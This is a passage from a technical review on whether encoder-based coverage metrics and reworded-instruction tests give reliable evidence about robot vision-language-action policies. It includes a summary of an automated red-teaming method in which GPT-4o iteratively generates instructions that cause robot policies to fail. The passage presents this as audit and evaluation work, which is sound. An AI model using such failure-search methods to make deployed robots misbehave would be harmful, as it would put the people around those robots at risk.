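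*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) had already applied the same idea to sentences. Its system, MultiMon, compares captions from a large collection and keeps the 150 pairs that CLIP's text encoder places closest together while a second text encoder, DistilRoBERTa, places them well apart. GPT-4 then describes the general patterns in these pairs and writes new examples of each. MultiMon found 14 patterns, including negation, spatial relations and the difference between "a few" and "many". Image generators made errors on 80.0% of the new pairs, compared with 20.5% of pairs from a baseline method.

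Language models asked to guess CLIP's failures without seeing the collected pairs named only two of the 14 patterns. A developer's own list of suspected blind spots may be similarly incomplete. Tong and colleagues could also steer the search towards one application, such as self-driving, for which every new pair about spatial relations or negation passed their threshold for high similarity. A robot developer could steer it towards household instructions before using CLIP to measure how well a set of instructions covers the expected ones. The result is weaker evidence about the policy itself, because π0 and similar policies process instructions with a language model rather than with CLIP's text encoder.

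### Left and right in ten encoders

When an encoder fails to match "a dog to the left of a sofa" with the right picture, the embedding may lack the information or contain it in a form that the caption comparison can't use. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) distinguished between these possibilities for ten encoders from the CLIP and SigLIP 2 families and their close relatives. They did not test DINO because the tests require a matching text encoder.

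Their first test used 206 photographs, in 103 pairs, of a small object to the left or right of a chair or table. Let $z(I)$ be the pooled embedding of a photograph, scaled to length 1, and $z(FI)$ the embedding of its mirror image. They split the embedding into two parts:

$$z^+=\tfrac12\big(z(I)+z(FI)\big),\qquad z^-=\tfrac12\big(z(I)-z(FI)\big).$$

Mirroring the photograph leaves $z^+$ unchanged and reverses the sign of $z^-$. For any linear score with weights $w$,

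$$w\cdot z(I)-w\cdot z(FI)=2\,w\cdot z^-,$$

so a linear classifier that distinguishes a photograph from its mirror image can do so only through $z^-$.

A linear classifier (a probe) trained on $z^-$ identified the correct side in 77% to 99% of photographs of unfamiliar object pairs, depending on the encoder, so the information had survived pooling. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou then tested whether a caption naming the correct side scored higher with a photograph than with its mirror image. After they corrected for some encoders' preference for one orientation regardless of caption, the success rate was 47% to 51%, no better than chance.

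Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions for a wording that worked. Nine encoders stayed near chance, and for the tenth the search found an oddly phrased caption with a median accuracy of 68%. The search was difficult because the direction from "right" captions to "left" captions was more than 85 degrees away from the direction that separated the photographs, so moving along one produces almost no movement along the other. They call this an access failure.

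But the chair or table stays near the centre of the photographs, and only the small object moves. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting which half of the picture the small object is in, without distinguishing which object is in which position.

The second test removed that cue. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cut two objects out of photographs and pasted them onto a plain background, with the first object to the left of, to the right of, above or below the second. The left and right versions used the same two positions with the objects swapped. A probe on the pooled vector could distinguish a horizontal arrangement from a vertical one almost perfectly, but it could not reliably identify which object was on which side.

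Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. To make sure the probes had enough data, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou planted an artificial signal of the same size in the same vectors, and the nonlinear probes recovered it at least 97.8% of the time. The information was still in the patches. If patch $j$ has feature $p_j$ and horizontal position $x_j$, running from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, one can compute

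$$X_I=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_j\,p_j.$$

The score for "A is left of B" is then $X_I\cdot(t_B-t_A)$, up to a scaling factor, where $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the text embeddings of the object names. The score is high when the patches that resemble B lie farther to the right than those that resemble A. With a second sum for vertical position, this formula identified the correct one of four arrangements 81% to 99% of the time without any training. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou call the loss of position information between the patches and the pooled vector a pooling failure.

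| Method | One object moves beside a chair or table | Two pasted objects exchange places |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the pooled vector | 65–94% (chance 50%) | 46–59% (chance 50%) |
| Linear probe on $z^-$ | 77–99% (chance 50%) | 48–56% (chance 50%) |
| Caption matching | 47–51% (chance 50%) | 25–31%, four arrangements (chance 25%) |
| Patch formula | 89–99% (chance 50%) | 81–99%, four arrangements (chance 25%) |

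Cluttered photographs gave a similar result to the artificial pasted cut-outs. On 1,224 questions about everyday scenes, probes on the pooled vector scored 48% to 53%. In a search through 118,287 photographs, the patch formula ranked the correct left-right arrangement above the reversed one 81% to 96% of the time, compared with 51% to 53% for ordinary caption matching. A robot's view of a table looks more like these scenes than like a single object beside a chair, so the pooling failure is the more relevant of the two.

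A policy such as π0 passes patch features to its later layers, so it may distinguish two arrangements that a metric that pools features from the same encoder cannot. The coverage figure would then give the developer no reason to collect the missing demonstrations.

### Distances between images

Coverage is measured by comparing images with each other, without using captions. The access failure is therefore harmless in itself, since anything in $z^-$ contributes to the distance between two images even if it can't be accessed through a caption. The measurement does depend on the size of that contribution.

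Mostajabdaveh and Zhou report that $z^-$ has a length of about 0.05. The distance between the embeddings of a photograph and its mirror image is twice that, or about 0.10. For vectors of length 1 and distance $D$, the cosine similarity is $1-D^2/2$, which gives about 0.995. The invented cup-and-plate example assumed 0.99, which is therefore plausible. When pasted objects swap places, half the difference between the embeddings has a length of 0.10 to 0.17, which implies a cosine similarity between about 0.98 and 0.94. A threshold of 0.95 would accept the swap with some of these encoders and reject it with others.

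These distances aren't zero, even though the probes failed. A probe works only if the embedding shifts in a consistent direction when the objects swap places, whatever the objects are, while any shift at all produces a nonzero distance. A coverage metric could therefore flag a swap that no probe can identify, provided that harmless changes shift the embedding less.

In a test close to this comparison, Cao and colleagues used each of 17 encoders (versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and classifiers trained on labelled images) to select, from the four views of a room, the view with the lowest average cosine similarity to the other three. If a change to the scene moved the embedding more than a change of camera position did, this rule would find the altered view. It succeeded 16.9% to 21.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When two objects had swapped places, it succeeded only 5.0% to 9.9% of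 the time.

Scores fell below chance because Cao and colleagues deliberately included unchanged views that look unusual, such as those where furniture blocks part of the room, and the rule kept choosing them. This makes the test harder than a typical coverage problem, and its rooms are computer-generated. A robot with a fixed camera would face far less variation in viewpoint. But for a camera on a moving wrist or a mobile base, the result suggests that a harmless change of viewpoint can shift the embedding more than swapping objects does. DINOv2 scored slightly below CLIP, at 16.9% to 18.6% overall, so replacing CLIP with DINOv2 would not have helped.

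An encoder can score low on pooled similarity and still retain the evidence. Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, on the task while keeping its image encoder frozen. On 201 questions about unfamiliar rooms, accuracy rose from 21.9% to 41.8% when the training included explanations as well as answers. For rotated objects, it rose from 23.9% to 58.2%. They ran each kind of training only once, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the frozen patch features clearly contained evidence that the original model had not used.

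### Fine detail and fixed blind spots

DINO's advantage is clearer for small local differences. In *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors*, Zhai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared frozen encoders on photographs of manufactured items, some with scratches, stains or missing parts. They pasted artificial damage onto one photograph of an undamaged item per product, then trained a small network for each encoder to turn the patch features of the damaged version back into those of the original. In a new photograph, they flagged the patches whose features the network changed most as likely damage.

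The first score in the table is the chance that a damaged item ranks as more suspicious than an undamaged one. The second measures how well the marked region overlaps the actual damage.

| Encoder | Recognising damaged items (chance 50%) | Locating the damage |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 79.0% | 70.9% |
| SigLIP | 87.8% | 71.1% |
| DINO and SigLIP combined | 92.5% | 87.2% |
| DINOv2 | 95.2% | 92.5% |
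| DINOv3 | 96.1% | 92.8% |

SigLIP recognised damage better than CLIP but was no better at locating it. The combined encoder, a pairing like the one in OpenVLA, scored between SigLIP and DINOv2. Zhai and colleagues chose which layer to read by testing DINOv3, which may favour that encoder somewhat, but this can hardly explain its 17-point lead over CLIP. DINOv3's tenth layer also gave better results than its twelfth, so an assessor who uses an encoder's final output by default may be discarding detail that the encoder computed.

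These scores come from individual patches, and a pooled coverage metric would dilute the same differences. Zhai and colleagues found that, for both SigLIP and DINOv2, the distance between the features of damaged and undamaged images grew with the area of the damage. Area is a poor guide to what a robot should do. The robot may need a completely different motion when a latch is open, even if the latch occupies only a few dozen pixels, but no change for a new tablecloth that fills half the picture. Orientation also caused errors. In one case the method, running on DINOv3, missed a defect in a screw that lay at a different angle from the screw in the training photograph.

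The loss can also depend on where in the picture a detail falls. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) filled square grids with random coloured cells and asked vision-language models to write out each grid as numbers. On 12-by-12 grids in three colours, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL identified 35% of the cells, when guessing would get 33%. The researchers then froze its image encoder and trained a small network to read the grid from the patch features. This network recovered every cell even on 32-by-32 grids, so most of the loss occurred after the encoder. Some of the difference comes from training, because the small network was trained on this one task and the language model was not.

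The encoders also lost information on finer grids. With 48 by 48 cells, each about 11 pixels wide, the small network recovered 72.3% of cells from Qwen3-VL's encoder and 98.8% from the encoder of InternVL3.5, another open model. The errors clustered at the same places in the image even when the grid size changed.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested the original SigLIP 2 weights from which Qwen3-VL's encoder was trained. Training inside the larger model had raised accuracy on the 48-by-48 grids from 57.9% to 72.3%, but many of the original weak places remained, so a blind spot can survive extensive further training. InternVL3.5's encoder, InternViT, has different origins and a different layout of weak places, which is some reason to expect that a second encoder from another family could catch what the first misses. SigLIP 2 would be a poor second encoder for many policies. For example, GR00T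 N1.7 probably already contains a version of it, because its backbone has the same architecture and size as Qwen3-VL's 2-billion-parameter model, which contains one.

This is likely to affect a robot only in a narrow range of cases. The details are about 8 to 11 pixels wide in a 512-pixel image and surrounded by clutter. A cup looks much larger than that in a camera image, but a screw or the end of a cable may not. An assessor could photograph such an object at many positions across the camera's view and check whether its presence changes the embedding at each one.

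### Changes that should not matter

A useful metric also has to ignore differences that leave the correct action unchanged. Encoders don't always do so, even when people can't see the difference. The lens, sensor, compression settings and any resizing leave faint traces in an image's pixels. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible Shortcuts* that encoders learn these traces because the traces help predict what a picture shows. For example, among images collected from the web, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

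To test this explanation, they recompressed the ImageNet photographs with 22 combinations of JPEG settings and varied how strongly the settings correlated with the subject. The stronger the correlation, the more accurately a probe could predict the JPEG settings from the trained network's embeddings. The probe also became better at predicting the camera make and the amount of resizing, although the researchers had not correlated either with the subject. When the correlation was perfect, images of two different subjects mixed together in the embedding space and were grouped by compression instead. A second experiment used three sets of 6.4 million captioned images that differed in how strongly camera settings correlated with the topic. The camera settings again affected a CLIP-style network most when the correlation was strongest.

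Stojnić and colleagues measure distraction using nearest neighbours, as embedding coverage does. For each test image, they give images of the correct class the same file processing as the test image and give all the others different processing, then reverse the arrangement. The change in classification accuracy shows how much the processing influences which images count as neighbours. For a network trained on computer-generated pictures, accuracy changed by 2.0 percentage points for JPEG settings and 6.1 for resizing. They describe this as comparable to a network trained on the original ImageNet, so the usual effect is modest.

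A camera's trace in the embeddings can distort a coverage estimate in either direction. If a developer films the same kitchen with two cameras and their traces separate the embeddings, the data look more diverse than they are. If the developer later fits the robot with a third camera, familiar scenes may fall outside the coverage radius and appear as gaps. The developer will then waste some time collecting unnecessary data, or may widen the radius until the familiar scenes count as covered again. Widening the radius is the dangerous response because it also admits differences in layout that matter.

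DINO encoders are less sensitive to these traces because they don't learn from labels or captions that the traces could help predict. They are still somewhat sensitive, because two crops of one photograph share the same traces, which can help the network match them. DINOv2's training also blurs images, shifts their colours and sometimes removes colour. When Stojnić and colleagues added these alterations to the training of another network, its sensitivity to the traces dropped sharply.

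They also trained an extra linear layer that can be added to a finished encoder to hide the JPEG settings while staying close to the original embedding. The layer reduced sensitivity to other traces too, and accuracy on ordinary recognition held steady or improved slightly. However, classification accuracy would not show whether the layer had also removed a detail that matters for grasping, so an assessor who adds such a layer should repeat the tests for blind spots.

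Small changes of viewpoint can cause false gaps as well. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, studied nine encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, on pictures of household objects from all sides. They defined the instability of an encoder $f$ at view $v$ as the average cosine distance from its embedding to those of the neighbouring views $N(v)$:

$$\operatorname{ins}_f(v)=\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)}d\big(f(I_v),f(I_u)\big),$$

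where $I_v$ is the image from view $v$. For each encoder, they labelled the 3% of views with the highest scores as unstable. Some of these views are ambiguous for any observer, such as a painting seen exactly edge-on. Others are merely unusual, probably because such views are rare in the encoder's training data.

The encoders' sets of unusual views barely overlapped, with an average overlap of 0.12 between two encoders, where 1 would mean identical sets. The average for stable views was 0.99, but most of that would be expected by chance, since two encoders that each picked 3% of views at random as unstable would still overlap by about 0.94 on the rest. The low overlap on unusual views may partly reflect the automatic clustering that Michalkiewicz and colleagues used to separate them from edge-on views.

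Turning an object a few degrees usually requires only a small adjustment to a robot's motion, so a large embedding distance can exaggerate the gap. But a large distance sometimes reflects a real problem. For the household objects, CLIP's top five guesses included the correct category for 68.7% of stable views, 42.6% of unusual views and 3.0% of edge-on views. A policy built on a similar encoder might misread the same views. Someone should look at the flagged picture, and if possible run the policy on it, before deciding whether more data would help.

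### From still images to robots

If two photographs from the operational design domain require clearly different actions but are within a coverage metric's radius of each other, the metric's coverage figure isn't evidence that the data include both situations. This is true however the policy responds to them. Testing for this requires only the photographs, the encoder and someone who knows the correct actions.

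Passing such tests is weaker evidence for the metric, because the photographs contain only differences that someone thought to include or that a reference encoder could detect, and a robot at work will encounter others.

A policy may also do better or worse than its encoder's scores suggest. It usually has more than one camera and receives new images as the arm moves, so a wrist camera may show in time that the cup is on the other side of the plate. But information in the patch features does not help if the later layers do not use it, and Qwen3-VL's performance on coloured grids suggests this can happen. A probe shows only that the information is available, so checking whether the policy uses it requires observing the policy's behaviour.

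Test results also depend on which weights are used. On grids of 32 by 32 cells, Zhang, Li and colleagues could recover 75.4% of the cells from the original SigLIP 2 and all of them from the version inside Qwen3-VL. Testing only the public encoder would have underestimated what the version in use retains. An assessor should therefore extract the encoder from the finished policy and test it on images from the robot's own cameras, compressed and resized in the same way as the policy's input.

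## Experiments with reworded robot instructions

Rewording an instruction changes the text but not the correct action, so the correct-action difference in the error bound is zero, leaving $Lr+\varepsilon(d)$. If a policy succeeds with the original wording and fails with the new one, it has reacted to a difference it should have ignored. In the cup-and-plate example, the policy instead missed a difference that mattered. Instruction coverage has to account for both problems, and most experiments so far concern the first.

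### Embodied Red Teaming

In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) searched automatically for feasible instructions that a robot would fail to follow. They gave GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a short task label, and it wrote five sets of instructions. They kept the set whose CLIP embeddings were most diverse, ran the policy on it, and put the instructions that failed into the next prompt as examples.

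Their main target was 3D-Diffuser, a policy that also processes its instructions with CLIP. The same encoder therefore supplied both the policy's input and the measure used to select sufficiently varied test sentences. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with 27 tasks, the success rate fell from 90% with the benchmark's own instructions to 53% with the generated ones. On RLBench, with 18 tasks, it fell from 79% to 3%. Karnik and colleagues suspect that RLBench's template-like training sentences made the policy more brittle.

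They also scored the diversity of each set of instructions in three ways. CLIP and BERT embeddings gave similar diversity scores for the benchmark's instructions, simple rephrasings of them and the generated instructions. BLEU, which compares sequences of words, showed clearly higher diversity for the generated ones. A developer who relied on CLIP diversity would have seen little difference between a test the policy passed 90% of the time and one it passed 53% of the time.

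But these scores average the distances between test sentences, while coverage depends on how far those sentences are from the training set. A set of test sentences could be farther from the training data without being more spread out. The similar diversity scores therefore don't establish that CLIP placed the failed instructions close to the training ones. Karnik and colleagues list the generated instructions in full, so an assessor could calculate their distances from the training instructions.

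CLIP must also have encoded the failed sentences at least somewhat differently from the training sentences. Otherwise, 3D-Diffuser would have received the same language input as in training and acted the same way. The policy responded to differences that CLIP preserved, but the averaged diversity score didn't show that they mattered.

Some of the failures may have occurred because the reworded instruction changed the task. For a task that involves pushing something into a drawer, the generated instruction with the lowest success rate was "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully", which asks for a different action. Other instructions are fair tests, such as "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself", but the policy never opened the drawer when given that one.

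### Transfer to GR-1 and OpenVLA

Instructions refined against 3D-Diffuser also lowered the success rate of GR-1, a ByteDance policy that learns from video before it learns from robot data. Karnik and colleagues took this as a sign of a vulnerability common to current robot models. However, Wu, Jing and colleagues (2023) state in *Unleashing Large-Scale Video Generative Pre-training for Visual Robot Manipulation* that GR-1 also encodes its instructions with CLIP, whose weights they froze throughout training. The transfer may therefore reflect the shared text encoder. It may also reflect CALVIN's training instructions, which both policies learned from. Separating the two explanations would take a third policy, trained on the same instructions with a different text encoder.

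Karnik and colleagues' test of OpenVLA gives a partial answer. OpenVLA processes instructions with the language model Llama 2. Its success rate at picking up a Coke can in simulation fell from 76% with one standard instruction to 30.8% with generated ones, so a policy can be sensitive to wording without using CLIP. But this test has the same weakness as the drawer example, because one of the failed instructions, "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can", doesn't mention lifting it.

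### Recent policies

Later studies control the rewording more carefully. Most use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in which developers normally train and test a policy on exactly the same sentences. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,092 paraphrases of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions for *LIBERO-Para*, varying the action and the object name separately. The success rates of all seven policy configurations they tested fell by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points, with π0.5 dropping from 97.6% to 71.4%. Renaming objects, such as calling the stove a "cooktop", lowered success rates the most. In 80% to 96% of failures the robot's path diverged from the correct one, which suggests that it had misidentified the task rather than attempted the right one and failed.

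The problem has since shrunk but not disappeared. *CoBoVLA* (2026) describes a policy that succeeds on 81.1% of these paraphrases, 10.3 points below its score with the original wording. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) points out that results also depend on how testers write the paraphrases. OpenVLA-OFT lost about 33 points on Kim and colleagues' paraphrases but only 10.4 on another set that covered the same ten tasks and kept the object names.

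Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, looked for the smallest wording changes that greatly affect a policy's success rate. They ran π0.5 on 50 scene layouts for each phrase. It turned on a stove every time when told "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time when told "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points. Because they were searching for large swings and did not correct for testing 426 pairs of phrases, these figures show that such swings exist but not how often a user would encounter one. In a separate test on ten tasks from its fine-tuning set, π0.5 succeeded 93.6% of the time with natural rephrasings.

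Deliberately convoluted wording had a larger effect, cutting π0.5's success from 97% to 47% on tasks in the fine-tuning set. On other tasks, success was 52% with the standard wording and 48% with the convoluted wording, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. Single-word edits also had more effect on fine-tuned tasks, where 44% of pairs showed a significant difference in success, compared with 5% on other tasks, about the rate expected by chance.

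Training on rephrased instructions helps but may not be enough. Watts and Cui's version of π0 was trained this way. On 12 simulated tasks, it succeeded 36.1% of the time with the standard instructions and 23.0% of the time with 363 phrases collected from people who had watched a video of each task. The size of that gap is uncertain because each task had only one standard instruction.

### Does embedding distance predict the damage?

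In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to paraphrase LIBERO's instructions and a separate sentence encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, to measure how close each paraphrase was to the original. They then ran three policies on the paraphrases and correlated similarity with the change in success. A positive correlation means that closer paraphrases reduced success less.

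The embedding's correlation was highest for the weakest policy, the original OpenVLA, at 0.47. It was 0.21 for OpenVLA-OFT and −0.02 for π0.5. A simple count of shared words did better for OpenVLA-OFT, at 0.34. These numbers are noisy because each paraphrase had only about eight trials. π0.5's success rate also fell only slightly on these paraphrases, which left little for any measure to predict.

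The table gives the original OpenVLA's results for each kind of rewording on LIBERO-Spatial, where the tasks differ only in which bowl the robot should pick up. The similarities are averages over all 40 LIBERO tasks. The last column gives results for a copy of the policy that Li and colleagues trained further on three kinds of rewording: synonyms, general paraphrases and new sentence structures.

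| Rewording | Average cosine similarity | Change in success (points) | Change after further training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.95 | −14.8 | +0.8 |
| General paraphrases | 0.91 | −38.0 | +2.0 |
| Typing errors and capitals | 0.91 | −28.8 | −6.8 |
| New sentence structure | 0.86 | −48.0 | −2.4 |
| Conversational phrasing | 0.81 | −28.0 | +2.0 |

Synonyms were closest to the original instructions and harmed performance the least, as a developer would hope. Conversational phrasings were the farthest from the originals but did much less harm than new sentence structures. On these averages, a threshold of 0.85 would accept the most harmful kind of rewording and reject a milder one.

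The further training took about an hour and removed nearly all the performance loss, even on the conversational phrasings that Li and colleagues had withheld. A copy trained for equally long on the original instructions still lost 32.0 points on the general paraphrases. Expanding the training set brings some new sentences closer to the data, so a coverage metric would reflect part of this improvement. But the paraphrases hurt performance much less after the training, even though their distances from the original instructions had not changed, so a radius that suits one policy may be far too wide for another.

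Kim and colleagues' results are more favourable to distance. Their measure is

$$PD=1-\tfrac12\,(S_K+S_T).$$

$S_K$ is the average similarity between each content word in the original instruction and the most similar word in the paraphrase, measured with Sentence-BERT embeddings. $S_T$ measures how well the grammatical structures match. Each trial is then weighted by $PD$, so that success on a distant paraphrase counts for more. If distance had nothing to do with success, the weighted and ordinary success rates would be about equal. The weighted rate was lower for all seven configurations (65.4% instead of 71.4% for π0.5), so more distant paraphrases failed more often.

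The two studies are compatible. Kim and colleagues changed object names, which caused most of the failures they observed, and they compared individual words. Li and colleagues kept every object reference and compared whole sentences, in which one unfamiliar noun has less influence. Kim and colleagues' measure also includes grammar, so its success isn't evidence that embeddings alone would work.

### Where the failure arises

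A policy can preserve the meaning of a reworded instruction internally and still produce the wrong motion. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested this on VLA-Adapter, in which a Qwen language model processes the instruction and a separate module generates the actions. Yin and Zhang compared the action for each reworded instruction with the actions for all ten original LIBERO-Goal instructions in the same scene. The closest match was the correct task 67.5% of the time for VLA-Adapter and 94.1% for π0.5, compared with 10% by chance.

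Yin and Zhang then ran original and reworded instructions side by side. They replaced the reworded instruction's Qwen features with those from the original just before the last block of the action module. This removed 96.8% of the difference between the predicted actions and raised success from 60% to 96%. They conclude that the language model preserves the task and the action module mishandles it.

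The swap alone doesn't prove this, since it would also repair features that had lost the task. A second experiment is more convincing. It used eight tasks to find 32 directions in feature space that separated original wordings from rewordings, then removed those directions from the features for two other tasks. The difference between actions fell by about half, while removing 32 random directions had no such effect. In 20 trials, success rose from 55% to 90%. Directions that carry over between tasks probably represent wording rather than the task.

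In the error bound, $L$ is large in this case because a feature change that should be harmless produces a large change in action. An own-encoder metric measured at the input to the action module could detect this if the developer set the radius according to how strongly the actions respond. A separate sentence encoder is not guaranteed to detect it, for the same reason that an outside image encoder is not.

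Even the policy's own language model can't always be assessed on text alone. VLA-Adapter's Qwen model processes the instruction together with the current camera image. When Yin and Zhang replaced that image with a fixed dummy picture for the language model only, success on paraphrases rose from 46.8% to 61.6%. The location of the fault also varies between policies. The best swap at a single layer recovered only 31.3% of the action difference in π0.5, and 10.5% in SmolVLA, a smaller policy.

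### When the scene predicts the task

A policy can pass a rewording test by ignoring the instruction. Lian and colleagues trained a policy without instructions. It nearly always failed on LIBERO-Goal, but it succeeded 90.2% of the time on LIBERO-Spatial, 99.6% on LIBERO-Object and 86.0% on LIBERO-Long. In those three suites, the picture was nearly always enough to identify the task.

Policies trained with instructions can behave similarly. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction to put the salad dressing in a basket with "xxx", and the robot followed nearly the same path. When they restored the instruction but removed the bottle, the gripper reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. They attribute the apparent robustness of such policies to memorised motions. But a policy might rely on the scene when the text is nonsense and still follow a meaningful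 instruction.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the policy a different task's training instruction while still scoring it on the original task. They define the language share as

$$\frac{\text{success with the correct instruction}-\text{success with the wrong one}}{\text{success with the correct instruction}}.$$

A share of 0% means that the wrong instruction made no difference.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
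|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 23% | 2% | 100% | 8% |
| π0.5 | 27% | 67% | 100% | 39% |

The LIBERO-Long figures are harder to interpret because the robot could not have carried out the wrong instruction in any of those scenes. Whether these policies ignore language depends on the policy and the task. Paraphrasing the instructions measurably reduced the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only on LIBERO-Goal, where the instruction alone identifies the task.

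Where the language share is low, instruction coverage is a poor guide to behaviour, because the wording may have no effect whether or not it is familiar. In six of the LIBERO-Object tests, the item named in the wrong instruction was on the table, but OpenVLA-OFT still fetched the item that usually went with the scene 96.0% of the time. Its training data included the sentence and the kind of scene, but not the two together. Separate coverage figures for text and images would therefore both have been close to 100%, despite the missing combination. An assessor should measure coverage over pairs of images and instructions, and run a wrong-instruction test before relying on the text part of the result.

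### What an embedding metric can register

An embedding metric is most likely to flag a rewording that introduces an unfamiliar object name or differs greatly from the training sentences. It is less reliable for small edits. In Watts and Cui's tests, changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised π0's success by 44 points, but CLIP would give the two versions identical embeddings because its standard tokenizer converts text to lower case.

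Watts and Cui report that π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time when told to "fire up the stove" but only 6% of the time when told to "turn on the stove", although the two instructions are close in meaning. "Turn on the stove" is, word for word, one of the LIBERO-Goal instructions used to fine-tune the policy. A text-only metric would therefore give the failing instruction a distance of zero from the fine-tuning data and the successful one a larger distance. The test probably took place in a different scene from LIBERO-Goal's, which is another reason to measure text and images together.

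"Place the bowl on the plate" and "drop the bowl on the plate" probably have similar embeddings, but they require different actions. Li and colleagues' checks caught a paraphrase that changed careful placing into dropping and had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the original. Their acceptable general paraphrases averaged 0.91, so a threshold loose enough to accept a typical harmless rewording would also have accepted the harmful one. Negation, one of the patterns that MultiMon found in CLIP's text encoder, carries the same risk. In these cases the correct-action difference is no longer zero. A test made up only of paraphrases can't reveal the error, so the developer also needs pairs of similar sentences that require different actions.

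## Comparisons of encoder distances with expert robot actions

Recorded demonstrations can show whether two inputs that an encoder places close together call for the same action. If two moments in a dataset have nearly the same embedding but the experts moved differently afterwards, the embedding probably leaves out a difference that matters. The gap between the two motions estimates the correct-action difference, which is the term of the error bound that no coverage metric limits. This gap is measured from joint angles rather than from another embedding.

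Distances from encoders trained without robot actions often match expert actions poorly. *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) plots a vision-language model's embeddings of single tasks, such as opening a microwave, in several simulated kitchens. The embeddings did not group by the robot's pose or its next action. *CLASS* (2025) shows a similar problem in a policy trained by ordinary imitation, where an image's nearest neighbours came from similar camera angles. After training on expert action sequences, the neighbours included views from other angles in which the expert then did the same thing.

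### The behavioural structure metric

Zhang and colleagues turned this comparison into a score in November 2026. The score covers a sample of states, each a single moment from a demonstration with images from three cameras.

The first step is to find each state's neighbours. For each state, the calculation averages the patch features of each of the three camera images, scales each average to length 1 and joins the results into one vector. The neighbours of state $i$ of task $\tau$, written $N_k^\tau(i)$, are the $k=10$ other states from the same task whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to that of state $i$.

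The second step compares what the expert did over the next $h=50$ steps. Each step consists of 14 numbers: for each of two arms, six joint positions relative to the current ones and the opening of the gripper. After rescaling, most of these numbers lie between −1 and 1. If $\tilde a_{i,n,m}$ is the $m$-th number at step $n$ after state $i$, the behavioural distance between two states is

$$d_B(i,j)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{14h}\sum_{n=1}^{h}\sum_{m=1}^{14}\big(\tilde a_{i,n,m}-\tilde a_{j,n,m}\big)^2}.$$

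The third step divides the average distance to the neighbours by the average distance to a random state from the same task. With $S_\tau$ for the states of task $\tau$ and $T$ for the set of tasks, the behavioural structure metric is

$$\mathrm{BSM}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{\tau\in T}\left[1-\frac{1}{|S_\tau|}\sum_{i\in S_\tau}\frac{\frac1k\sum_{j\in N_k^\tau(i)}d_B(i,j)}{\mathbb{E}_{j\in S_\tau,\,j\ne i}\,d_B(i,j)}\right].$$

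A score of 1 means that neighbouring states always led to identical actions. A score of 0 means that their actions agreed no more than those of random states, and a negative score means that they agreed less. *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (2026) uses a simpler check. It takes the change in embedding during a movement, finds the ten nearest such changes, and counts how many involve motion in the same direction.

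An invented example uses four states from the cup-and-plate task, two with the cup on the left and two with it on the right, with $k=1$. The behavioural distance is 0.1 between states with the cup on the same side and 0.7 between states with it on opposite sides. The average behavioural distance from any state to the other three is $(0.1+0.7+0.7)/3=0.5$. An encoder that pairs states by the cup's side scores $1-0.1/0.5=0.8$. An encoder that pairs them by lighting, so that each state's nearest neighbour has the cup on the opposite side, scores $1-0.7/0.5=-0.4$.

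Because the score is an average, it can hide rare errors. In a larger dataset with the same distances, an encoder that picked the wrong side for 5% of states would still get a respectable score of $0.95\times0.8-0.05\times0.4=0.74$, but a policy that made the same errors could reach to the wrong side of the plate in one scene out of 20. An assessor needs the largest behavioural distances among close pairs as well as the average score.

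### A study of 14 encoders

Zhang and colleagues designed the metric to choose which frozen encoder a policy's features should be trained to resemble during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 16 simulated two-armed tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each, and repeated the training with 14 target encoders. Eleven were public. The others were an untrained network with random weights, a fine-tuned π0, and a version of π0.5 trained on demonstrations in perturbed scenes.

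They then ran each policy for 800 episodes in clean scenes like those in the training data, and for another 800 in scenes with five distracting objects and random textures and lighting. The table gives selected results. The VGGT model reconstructs 3D geometry, and MAE is an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

| Target encoder | Metric, clean scenes | Metric, perturbed scenes | Policy's success in perturbed scenes |
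|---|---|---|---|
| None (metric is for π0.5 before fine-tuning) | 0.591 | 0.497 | 58.1% |
| π0.5 trained on perturbed scenes | 0.670 | 0.669 | 83.1% |
| π0 fine-tuned on the 16 tasks | 0.669 | 0.636 | 49.0% |
| DINOv2 | 0.562 | 0.457 | 36.4% |
| SigLIP | 0.534 | 0.407 | 36.1% |
| VGGT | 0.449 | 0.378 | 47.8% |
| MAE | 0.529 | 0.133 | 19.1% |
| Network with random weights | 0.495 | 0.080 | 7.1% |

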